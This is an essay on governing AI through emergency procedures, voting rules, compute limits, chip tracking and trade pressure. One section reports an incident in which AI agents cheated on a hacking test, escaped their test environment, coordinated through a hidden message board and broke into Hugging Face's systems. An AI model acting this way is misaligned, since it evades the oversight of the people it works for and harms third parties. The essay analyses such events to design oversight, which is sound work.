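If a council cannot agree on whether to allow an inspection, the inspection goes ahead under the Chemical Weapons Convention but would not under the test-ban treaty. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a surprise inspection of another. The 41-member Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop it, which takes three-quarters of its members, or 31 votes. Under the test-ban treaty, the 51-member council would have 96 hours to decide, and an inspection would need at least 30 votes to go ahead.

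The chemical weapons rule makes obstruction difficult, but no state demanded an inspection under it in the convention's first 25 years. A government that accuses another and finds nothing will look foolish, and it may face an inspection in return. The host can also delay access to the site for up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country, long enough to delete a lot of evidence from a data centre.

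The UN Security Council can bind every member state almost at once. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it unanimously adopted resolution 1373, which required all countries to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and report on their progress within 90 days. A treaty on terrorist financing had existed for almost two years, but only four states had ratified it by the time of the attacks. In its haste, the Council did not define terrorism, which left governments free to apply the word to their own opponents.

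The Council is fast only when its five permanent members agree, since each can veto a resolution. In 2020 a dispute between the United States and China over whether to mention the WHO delayed the Council's first resolution on Covid-19 until 1 July, 100 days after the UN Secretary-General had called for a worldwide ceasefire during the pandemic.

An international body can also be slow to act when no state has a veto. Under the health regulations, a government has 48 hours to assess a worrying outbreak and another 24 to notify the WHO if it may be an international emergency. The WHO's director-general can then declare an emergency after consulting a committee of experts, and no state can block the declaration. The WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Its committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree, so the director-general, Tedros Adhanom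 Ghebreyesus, waited until 30 January to declare an emergency. Confirmed cases rose from 581 to 7,818 in the week between the meeting and the declaration.

Some of the experts had thought it too early for a declaration because the regulations offered no intermediate level of alert. They also had to rely heavily on what China told them. An independent panel concluded in 2021 that the WHO could have declared the emergency at least a week sooner. But an earlier declaration might not have changed much. Governments did not have to follow the advice that came with it, and the panel found that many countries did little during February, after the declaration.

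### How many votes should an order need?

A council that needs few votes to act will catch more real emergencies and also raise more false alarms. Suppose nine members judge independently. Each recognises a real emergency 80 per cent of the time and wrongly sees one 20 per cent of the time. In a real emergency, the chance that exactly *k* members vote to act is

C(9, *k*) × 0.8^*k* × 0.2^(9 − *k*)

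where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of nine. Adding the results for five, six, seven, eight and nine votes gives the chance that a simple majority acts, which is 98 per cent. Swapping 0.8 and 0.2 gives the chance of a false alarm, which is 2 per cent. The table compares other rules.

| Rule | Real emergencies caught | False alarms acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Act unless seven members object | 99.97% | 26% |
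| Five votes to act | 98% | 2% |
| Six votes to act | 91% | 0.3% |
| Seven votes to act | 74% | 0.03% |
| All nine votes to act | 13% | Almost none |

The rule at the top works like the one for chemical weapons inspections. A body using it would almost never miss a real emergency but would act on about a quarter of false alarms, so the rule suits measures that do little harm when they turn out to be unnecessary. Inspections may meet that condition, but an order to delete a model does not.

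The best rule also depends on how rare emergencies are. Suppose only two of every 100 alarms are real. If the council requires five votes, it will on average act on about two real emergencies and two false ones, so about half of its orders will be mistakes. Requiring six votes cuts that share to about 14 per cent, and the council still acts on 91 per cent of real emergencies.

When a decision must come within hours, some of the nine members may be unreachable. If two are absent and seven votes are required, all the remaining members must agree, and the body catches only 21 per cent of real emergencies. If five votes are required, it still catches 85 per cent.

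Vetoes block many justified orders even when the people who hold them are fairly reliable. If five members can each veto an order, and each independently blocks a justified order one time in ten, only 59 per cent of justified orders get through (0.9^5).

All these figures are correct only if members make their mistakes independently, which states rarely do. Allies share intelligence, so one wrong report can mislead all of them. Small countries may follow a powerful one because they depend on it for trade or defence. Every member may also rely on the same company's account of what its model did. If five of the nine always vote together, they decide every majority vote, and the council is no more accurate than a single member, catching 80 per cent of real emergencies and acting on 20 per cent of false alarms.

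States' mistakes also follow their interests, since a government is most likely to block an order that would stop its own company or army. If all five veto-holders objected to the same few orders, more than 59 per cent would pass, but the blocked ones would probably include those against the most powerful developers. A designer can reduce these problems by appointing experts who do not take instructions from governments, and by giving them evidence from several sources. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, neither the state that requests a surprise inspection nor the state to be inspected can vote on blocking it. An AI council could exclude the developer's home state from voting in the same way, although the United States and China might refuse to join on those terms.

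### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. They were trying to cheat on a test of hacking skill, which they were taking in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

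People inside OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the attack. In late May one team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for each other. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. Staff traced the activity to agents in the hacking test, which were using an internal software service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

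The agents overloaded that service on 4 July, and it crashed. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, found that someone or something had taken control of the service, rebuilt it and closed the known gaps. The people leading the response did not know about the message board or how much the agents were communicating. The company allowed hacking tests to resume on 7 July.

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July. They broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and continued the attack until 13 July. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on a single machine to having administrator-level access across several of the company's computer clusters. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack.

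Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, that nobody yet knew which model it used, and that the company had gone to law enforcement. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

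On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attackers had reached any of OpenAI's data. By then OpenAI's agents were attacking its own research systems. An alert came on 19 July at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. On 20 July they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. By 23 July it had also notified the European Commission, as a spokesman confirmed in Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*.

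Published accounts differ on some of these dates. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack from 9 to 13 July, based on the best information available that month. OpenAI's later log shows the agents online on 8 July, inside another company's customer account on 9 July and inside Hugging Face on 11 July, so the start date depends on which of these events counts as the start of the attack. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates OpenAI's first message to Hugging Face to 16 July. The technical report gives 17 July, which is more reliable because OpenAI has the records.

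In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion into its own systems days earlier, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to connect the alert to that intrusion.

Most of what is known about OpenAI's side comes from OpenAI. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, spent six unpaid days at OpenAI's offices. But they mainly studied what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, and OpenAI's own investigation was outside their remit. The company benefits from looking competent, so its admissions about May and June are probably more reliable than its explanations for them.

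### Which procedure could have mattered?

The table shows when each of the procedures above would have produced a result if it had applied to AI and started on 5 July, when OpenAI opened its security incident. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July.

| Procedure | Clock | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Notification under the health regulations | 48 hours to assess, then 24 to notify | Notice by 8 July |
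| Chemical weapons inspection | 12 hours to block it, then up to 108 hours between arrival and access | Access by 10 July if inspectors travel at once |
| Test-ban inspection | Vote within 96 hours, arrival within six days | Arrival by 11 July |
| Security Council resolution, as in 2001 | 17 days | Binding rules on 22 July |
| WHO emergency declaration, as in 2020 | 30 days | Declaration on 4 August |
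| New convention, as in 1986 | Five months | Adoption in December 2026 |
| Montreal adjustment | At least one year, with notice | July 2027 |
| Health regulations opt-out | About 16 months, with notice | November 2027 |
| Tacit acceptance in shipping | About two years, with notice | July 2028 |

Only notification and a chemical weapons inspection would have produced a result before the break-in. The inspection could have started only after notification, because no government knew there was anything to inspect.

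The laws in force would probably not have required it. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will require a report within 72 hours from the start of 2027. But all three states define a critical incident so narrowly that, according to Fischer and Presta, none of the AI breakouts so far has clearly qualified.

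The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether even this attack qualifies, because it caused no deaths, no damage to critical infrastructure and arguably no serious harm to property. The events of 27 June and 5 July would be even harder to fit into the definition of a serious incident, because the damage known at that stage was inside OpenAI. A useful duty to report would have to cover near misses as well as accidents.

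To stop the agents, whoever received the notice would also have needed the power to keep the hacking tests suspended on 7 July, or enough influence to persuade OpenAI to suspend them. Such a power could be written like the chemical weapons rule. When a model with strong hacking skills escapes its test environment, the developer would have to stop the test and could restart it only with an outside reviewer's approval. A slow review would then delay the developer instead of leaving the public exposed. Applying the rule to every odd laboratory result would hold up too much work, so it should cover only serious breaches, such as a model reaching the internet after its developer had cut off its access.

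Notification might also have helped after the break-in. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not make the connection until 20 July, and in the meantime its agents took over part of OpenAI's research network. An office that received both companies' reports might have connected them several days sooner.

A national regulator could have done all this, because both companies are based in the United States. The case for an international body is stronger when the victim is abroad. Fischer and Presta report that when an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company waited a month to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after a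 newspaper asked. In September OpenAI said it had notified dozens of other organisations, some run by governments, about possible harm from its models, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity*.

The 1986 nuclear convention avoids the problem of the public inbox by having each member name a contact point for receiving warnings, while the IAEA keeps its own open around the clock. AI regulators would need the same, since the alerts of 27 June and 19 July, the incident of 5 July and the break-in of 11 July all fell on weekends. A direct channel between Washington and Beijing would serve a similar purpose for incidents that either government might mistake for an attack by the other.

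Fast legal powers also help little if officials take months to decide whether to use them. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. Fischer and Presta report that its AI Office found the disclosure insufficient and began to investigate. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

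### Stopping first and voting later

The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours. Even if alerted at the start, a council with 12 hours to vote would have finished at about the same time as the agents. During an attack, only people already on duty or automatic controls can act in time.

One answer is to let a few duty officers order a short stop and require a council to vote on anything longer. Suppose any one of three officers can halt a test or a training run for 72 hours, and five of the nine council members must agree to extend the halt. If the officers are as accurate as the members in the earlier example and everyone judges independently, at least one officer will act in 99 per cent of real emergencies and 49 per cent of false alarms. The council will extend 98 per cent of the justified halts and 2 per cent of the mistaken ones. Overall, about 97 per cent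 of real emergencies and 1 per cent of false alarms will lead to a halt longer than 72 hours.

Letting an officer order a 72-hour halt works only if the halt does little harm. A paused training run can usually resume, but switching off a model that hospitals depend on might injure people within minutes. An officer could also abuse this power by ordering repeated short halts against the same company, so the rules would need to limit repeat halts and require a review after each fast decision.

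AI researchers called for faster oversight well before the Hugging Face incident. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued that national institutions need strong technical expertise and the authority to act swiftly, because AI changes too fast for inflexible laws. They wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models and to pause it if worrying abilities appeared. In the version *Science* published in 2024, they proposed rules that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capability milestones and relax if progress slowed.

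Automatic rules remove the delay of a vote, and no state can veto them once they are in force. Governments debate the thresholds in advance, when conditions are calmer. But a threshold can be wrong, and a developer has good reason to make a model look less capable than it is. A rule triggered by a plain event, such as a model reaching the internet without permission, is harder to dispute than one triggered by a test score.

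People can fail to recognise even a plain event. OpenAI's staff had full authority to stop the hacking test on 27 June, without waiting for a foreign government or a committee. They had traced the activity to the agents but judged that the test could continue. A week later, the leaders of the security response did not know about a message board that colleagues had seen in May. An authority that relied on the company's own reports would have known even less.

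## Checking compliance without watching everyone

The amount of surveillance an AI agreement needs depends mainly on how much equipment the dangerous activity takes. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may require 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips. That many chips fill large buildings and use as much electricity as a town, so inspectors can find them without monitoring everyone else. Running the finished model takes only a few chips. If people could train a dangerous model on a home computer, checking compliance would require monitoring homes, which comes close to Bostrom's surveillance scheme.

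### The limits in the draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an agreement that limits both the number of arithmetic operations used in training and the number of chips people may keep unregistered. It counts chips in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second.

| Activity | Rule |
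|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training an existing model further with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Other training with more than 10^22 operations | Needs approval from inspectors |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Free |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only in a registered site open to inspection |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years for 10^24. The owner of a small unregistered cluster could therefore avoid the approval rule, but a banned training run would be very slow.

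The ban starts at a low level. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and the largest training runs exceed 10^26, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Two of the proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) set their bans higher, at 10^27.

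### Following the chips

Chip production is the easiest stage to watch. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory those processors need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Under the draft, officials would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a registered site, and governments would give 14 days' notice before anyone moved it again. Officials would see chipmakers' order books and their customers' plans for expansion, but would learn very little about private individuals.

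Chips already sold are harder to trace because many pass through distributors and small resellers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace much of the rest with further work, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten checks that the American government could introduce within about a year. Checking export documents is not invasive, but it is among the least effective methods because smugglers can forge the papers. Visiting the site is invasive and highly effective, though smugglers can fool inspectors too. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege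 that the men replaced the smuggled servers with fakes carrying copied labels and serial numbers, and that one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

Avellar and Grunewald rate only one location check as both highly effective and non-invasive. In this check, a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby without revealing what it is computing. But the method is new to export control, and it cannot track a chip that is switched off.

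### Finding the data centres

Under the draft agreement, members would have 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, with its location and the type and number of its chips. They would then update the register at least every 90 days. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely. If the register leaked, competitors would learn how much computing power a company has, and foreign armies might learn which buildings to attack.

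Someone must also look for sites that are missing from the register. Satellites can find most of the large ones, because a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. A site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container and needs only ordinary air conditioning.

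The world probably has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 with enough power for 100 chips. Millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity as a 100-chip site, so electricity bills would not reveal such a site.

Enforcing the draft's low limit would therefore require a much wider search than satellites can manage. Scher and colleagues' figures suggest that a hidden site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could complete a banned run in 12 days, and one with 100 in about four months. Governments would have to look for such sites through sales records, informants, interviews with technicians and police searches. A limit of 10^27 would allow far more powerful models, but it would be much easier to enforce, because a site with 10,000 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed would take about eight years to reach it.

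### Inspecting them

Inspectors can count chips, test whether they work and compare serial numbers with the register. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as usable now but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The draft would allow permanent inspectors and tamper-proof cameras at registered sites. The inspectors and cameras would mainly reveal a company's equipment, layout and staff movements.

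If members suspect a hidden site, the host government would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But every member of the Executive Council would first have to approve the inspection, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The draft relies on the two countries' intelligence agencies to make up for this serious weakness.

Military sites are the hardest to check. Barnett warns that states may refuse to open them, which would leave even an honest government unable to prove it had no secret project. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections of nuclear sites despite their deep distrust of each other. But a data centre may be more sensitive than a missile base, because it can hold an intelligence agency's files. The draft would let states rely more on automated checks at sensitive sites and admit foreign inspectors to fewer areas.

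### Confirming what the chips did

A chip looks the same whether it is training a banned model or answering customers' questions. But training usually requires chips to exchange much more data, so inspectors could install slow connections that allow a model to run but prevent large-scale training. They could also measure electricity use, or rerun a sample of the operator's declared work and compare the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world instead of monitoring each chip.

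Such methods could protect secrets if the equipment reported only whether the operator's declaration was true, but they are not ready to rely on. Scher and colleagues expected in 2025 that developing chips able to withstand covert tampering by a foreign state would take another two to five years. Until inspectors have a reliable method, the draft would require operators to switch off any chips whose use nobody can verify.

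Trade secrets are most exposed at this stage. Before any training run above 10^22 operations, a developer would have to show officials all its code and data, and both an American and a Chinese inspector would have to approve the run in writing. The data might include medical or banking records. The draft forbids inspectors from taking files away, but they could still remember useful ideas they saw.

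People who only use AI would keep most of their privacy as long as no dangerous model existed. Once one did, Barnett says, governments would have to detect forbidden uses or ensure that chips ran only approved models. Detecting forbidden uses could mean scanning people's requests, including questions about their health or politics. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

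Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes any model that could substantially help develop a more dangerous successor. Scher and colleagues thought the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable of this, but AI has advanced a lot since.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

People who work on a secret project may reveal what satellites and instruments miss. The draft would create anonymous reporting channels, ban retaliation, cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent reporting, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. These measures expose an employer's secrets only when someone chooses to report them, but a malicious or mistaken report could harm innocent people.

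Interviews are more intrusive because the authority chooses whom to question. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and each researcher's own government could send an observer. The observer might protect the researcher from foreign pressure, but could also frighten a researcher who wanted to report that government.

### Restrictions on research

The draft bans some AI research partly so that nobody finds ways to train the same model with less computing power. In June 2026 Scher, who helped write the draft, published *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which describes 28 measures governments could use to check that researchers are obeying such a ban. It sorts the measures into four groups and ranks each group informally by costs and benefits.

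Scher ranks whistleblowers first for finding secret projects. For known AI organisations, the top-ranked measure is automated review of their code, and for registered chips, it is checking that training runs use no new methods. The fourth group of measures is meant to stop dangerous tools and knowledge from spreading, and its first priority is to prevent the development of AI that can do AI research.

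Scher describes whistleblowing as minimally invasive and says some other measures would need extreme care, but does not rate how intrusive each one is. The table sorts all 28 measures by what they would mainly expose or restrict.

| Mainly affected | Measures |
|---|---|
| Little beyond what people volunteer or companies release | Whistleblowing, public orders from leaders to comply, advice to researchers, signed statements from employees, tests of AI models |
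| Company secrets and products | Automated code review, resident auditors, records on request, monitoring of chip design and chip factories, checks on training methods, training data and chip use, lists of approved models, limits on developing and spreading AI that can do research |
| Freedom to study and publish | Registration of research plans, review before publication, secrecy about algorithms and data |
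| Private lives and communications | Interviews, lie detectors, spying on known suspects, searches for unknown ones, search warrants, sting operations, monitoring software on work devices, workplaces without personal phones, scanning of what people ask AI models |

Small experiments are the main gap. Scher cites research showing that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, which is half the draft's registration limit. Scher knows of no way to find all such clusters. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so rule-breakers might eventually need a big monitored cluster, where inspectors could notice an unfamiliar method. This argument is good as long as dangerous models require big clusters.

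The draft agreement seriously threatens free inquiry because it would bar people from funding, teaching, supervising or publishing prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal, but Scher admits that it is hard to predict where research will lead. Careful scientists might avoid even safety research, because methods that make a model follow instructions better also tend to make it more useful. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could also widen the ban immediately, for up to 30 days without the council's approval.

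Governments have restricted useful research before. American arms-export rules treated cryptography, which now protects online payments, as a military item until 1996, and officials have imposed secrecy orders on hundreds of cryptography patent applications.

Scher, too, warns that governments could use the measures for repression. The ban would mostly affect the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to advance frontier AI, so it would not amount to mass surveillance. But those people are also the best qualified to say when the authority is wrong about a technical danger.

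### What happens when training gets cheaper

Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years (10^24 ÷ 3^5).

Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second, so they need five years for 10^24 operations and about a week for 4 × 10^21. The draft's figure of two years for 10^24 assumes higher usage and a faster number format. If a result that takes 10^24 operations today came to need only 4 × 10^21, a cluster too small to register could produce it in a week instead of five years.

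Recent estimates of the yearly improvement vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six times. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts it at several times, possibly ten or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure.

| Improvement each year | Source | Years until 16 chips need only about a week |
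|---|---|---|
| 2 times | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 8 |
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues | 5 |
| 6 times | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 3 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, as a possibility | 2.4 |
| 60 times | MIRI | 1.3 |

The highest rate describes how quickly developers catch up with abilities another model already has, and it depends partly on subjective weights. It also cannot last, because after five years at that rate, a run of 10^24 operations would take these chips less than a second.

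Some evidence also suggests slower progress on small clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large models more than small ones. An agreement that kept training runs small might therefore slow progress. Threefold is a reasonable middle assumption, but a designer should also plan for a faster rate.

At the threefold rate, keeping the same level of protection for five years would mean cutting the registration limit from 16 H100-equivalents to about 0.07, less than a high-end gaming card provides. Inspectors who started with about a thousand large data centres would have to look for tens of thousands of smaller sites, and eventually watch millions of businesses and homes. Falling prices would make inspection even harder. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that a dollar buys 49 per cent more chip performance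 each year. At that rate, computing power that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $68,000 in 2030.

Surveillance can therefore stay narrow only for a limited time, unless the agreement also slows research. Slowing research would keep inspectors out of most homes but put thousands of scientists under close watch. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they say it would be morally undesirable to try.

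The time available depends on how much computing a dangerous model takes. Developers have already released models trained with more than 10^24 operations without causing a catastrophe. If a dangerous model takes 10^27 operations today, it would be about 11 years at the threefold rate before 16 chips could train one in a week.

### Can a temporary limit be enough?

Supporters of compute limits can reply that a limit need not be permanent. Even a few years would help safety research and defences catch up. A temporary limit could also keep surveillance narrow, because the authority could watch only large data centres and close when small clusters became powerful enough to matter.

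This is a good argument for a limit, but the world may not be ready when time runs out. Better training methods will eventually let many more people build a dangerous model on small computers, whether or not safety research has succeeded, and Scher and colleagues think safety may take decades. If the world is not ready by then, governments will have to either let the limit lapse or extend surveillance to small computers. Officials who already have inspectors, registers and legal powers will probably find it easier to extend them. They may also act too late, because Barnett sees no reliable way to know in advance when control will become impossible.

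A treaty could reduce the temptation by setting a minimum size for the clusters the authority may monitor and requiring every member to ratify any reduction. That would keep monitoring from gradually expanding to home computers, but it would also delay the authority's response if a model that could run on those computers turned out to be catastrophic.

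## Making states and companies comply

Once inspectors or whistleblowers expose a violation, somebody has to make the violator stop. In a December *Foreign Affairs* essay, Robert Trager (2026), who helps lead the University of Oxford's work on AI governance, proposes doing this through trade. A new international standards body would judge whether governments regulate AI properly and publicly list those that don't. Members would then restrict trade in AI technology with the listed countries.

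### A list of countries that fail

The standards body might require each government to ban models that pose serious biological risks, order outside safety tests, and let AI develop its own successors only under supervision that can stop the process. Because laws are public, the body could check whether a country had adopted a standard by reading its statutes and executive orders, and it would not inspect companies. Members could refuse AI products from listed countries and stop selling them chips, cloud services and the most capable models. The Netherlands could withhold chip-printing machines, and South Korea memory chips. Trager thinks governments could set the body up within months.

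In an earlier version of the idea, Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) suggest keeping members from cheating on the trade restrictions by making enforcement a condition of certification. A country that continued to supply a listed state could then lose its own certificate.

Reading statutes doesn't show whether anyone enforces them. Actualno's *„Сив списък“ за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of the essay, describes a partial remedy. Companies that rent out computing power would look for violations on their systems and report them, much as banks report suspicious payments. Trager accepts that the body could not stop secret government projects unless members also tracked chips and inspected sites.

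According to the summary, the United States and China would hold permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, though neither would be exempt from the standards. If listing required consensus, each could block its own listing. Trager's plan therefore puts much more pressure on other countries than on the two that matter most.

### The record of the Financial Action Task Force

Trager's main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7, a group of rich democracies, created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a declaration, without a treaty. Seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it adopted eight new recommendations on terrorist financing. Its membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards.

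The FATF can write a rule in weeks, but punishing a country takes much longer. Experts from other countries first review the country's laws and visit to see whether officials apply them. A country that does badly usually has about a year to improve before it goes on the "grey list", where it is given a plan of reforms to complete. The worst cases go on the "black list", which in 2025 held only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

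Banks impose most of the punishment. A bank that mishandles a risky customer can face fines of billions of dollars and lose the partners it needs to process dollar payments, so many banks avoid listed countries altogether. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimate that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP.

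This pressure does change laws. The political scientist Julia Morse (2019) found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that listing significantly increased the number of countries that made terrorist financing a crime. Shlomit Wagman (2026), who chaired the FATF's risk group, goes further in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* and says the FATF changed behaviour at scale. She knows the system well but is also defending her own work. The FATF's own 2022 review of its results found that 76 per cent of countries had adequate laws, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many made poor use of them. An AI standards body might likewise lead to many new laws but much less change inside laboratories.

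Some governments have also used the FATF's rules as an excuse to attack their critics. In December 2020 Uganda, which was on the grey list, froze the bank accounts of two prominent civil society groups over alleged terrorist financing, weeks before an election. The same month, Turkey passed a law that it presented as meeting FATF standards. The law let the interior ministry suspend officers of private associations who faced terrorism charges, and Turkey often brings such charges against activists. The FATF began to study these side effects in 2021, and in 2023 it rewrote its recommendation on charities to require focused and proportionate measures.

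A government that wants to leave the grey list has a strong reason to make its controls too strict, because reviewers look mainly for weak ones. AI standards could create the same incentive. A government might jail an independent researcher or ban encrypted software and call it compliance. To discourage this, reviewers should count an abusive law as a failure, just as they would a missing one.

The FATF has been much gentler with powerful countries. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on identifying companies' real owners. The FATF did not list the United States, and Congress did not pass a law to fix the problem until 2021. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from that law. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but by 2025 it had not put Russia on either list, despite Ukraine's requests.

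Part of the FATF's strength comes from American power, because banks fear American fines and the loss of access to dollars. An AI body could rely on American power too, since the United States dominates the supply of advanced chips and models. But nobody could use that power to make the United States itself comply.

### Closing markets to unsafe companies

AI companies have also made promises, but with no penalties for breaking them. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest American developers signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to impose sanctions.

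Countries that buy AI could penalise companies that break safety rules by shutting them out of the market. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and EU members to pool their markets and admit only companies that test their models before release and accept independent audits. Each government already controls its own market, so none would need permission from the United States or China. A ban could take effect within weeks where the law already allowed it.

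The weakness of market rules is that a model can do harm before anyone sells it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test inside OpenAI. A market rule would therefore have to cover everything a company does, so that a company that tests unsafely in California could lose the right to sell an older, safer product in Japan.

Companies may also care less about foreign buyers than the proposal assumes, and a threat to stop buying is weak against a company that is already reluctant to sell. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* points out that American developers already have reasons to ration access abroad, including the fear of misuse and a possible shortage of computing capacity. When Anthropic first offered Mythos to selected partners in April 2026, it included no company or government outside the United States.

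If the American government defended its companies, the buyers could suffer more than the companies. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* considers a related conflict, in which American allies build their own advanced AI. Leicht, a policy researcher, thinks Washington might respond by imposing tariffs, blocking sales of Nvidia chips and sharing less intelligence. The allies could threaten to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory chips in return, but he thinks they probably won't organise in time.

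Medium-sized countries sometimes resist pressure from larger ones. Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* reports that European governments stood by Denmark when President Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland, and that he backed down after financial markets also reacted badly. Japan's prime minister refused to retract a statement about Taiwan despite Chinese limits on the sale of critical minerals. But the article gives more examples of weakness than of defiance. In both successful cases, governments were defending territory or national security, and they might find it harder to accept similar losses over a safety audit.

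No market coalition exists yet. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that Finland and Norway led a joint call for controls on frontier AI, backed by countries including Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but Britain did not join. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* concludes that such countries cannot enforce a pause and should concentrate on drafting standards that both superpowers might adopt out of self-interest. That seems right about a pause but too pessimistic about audits, which cost a company much less than losing the European, Indian and Japanese markets together.

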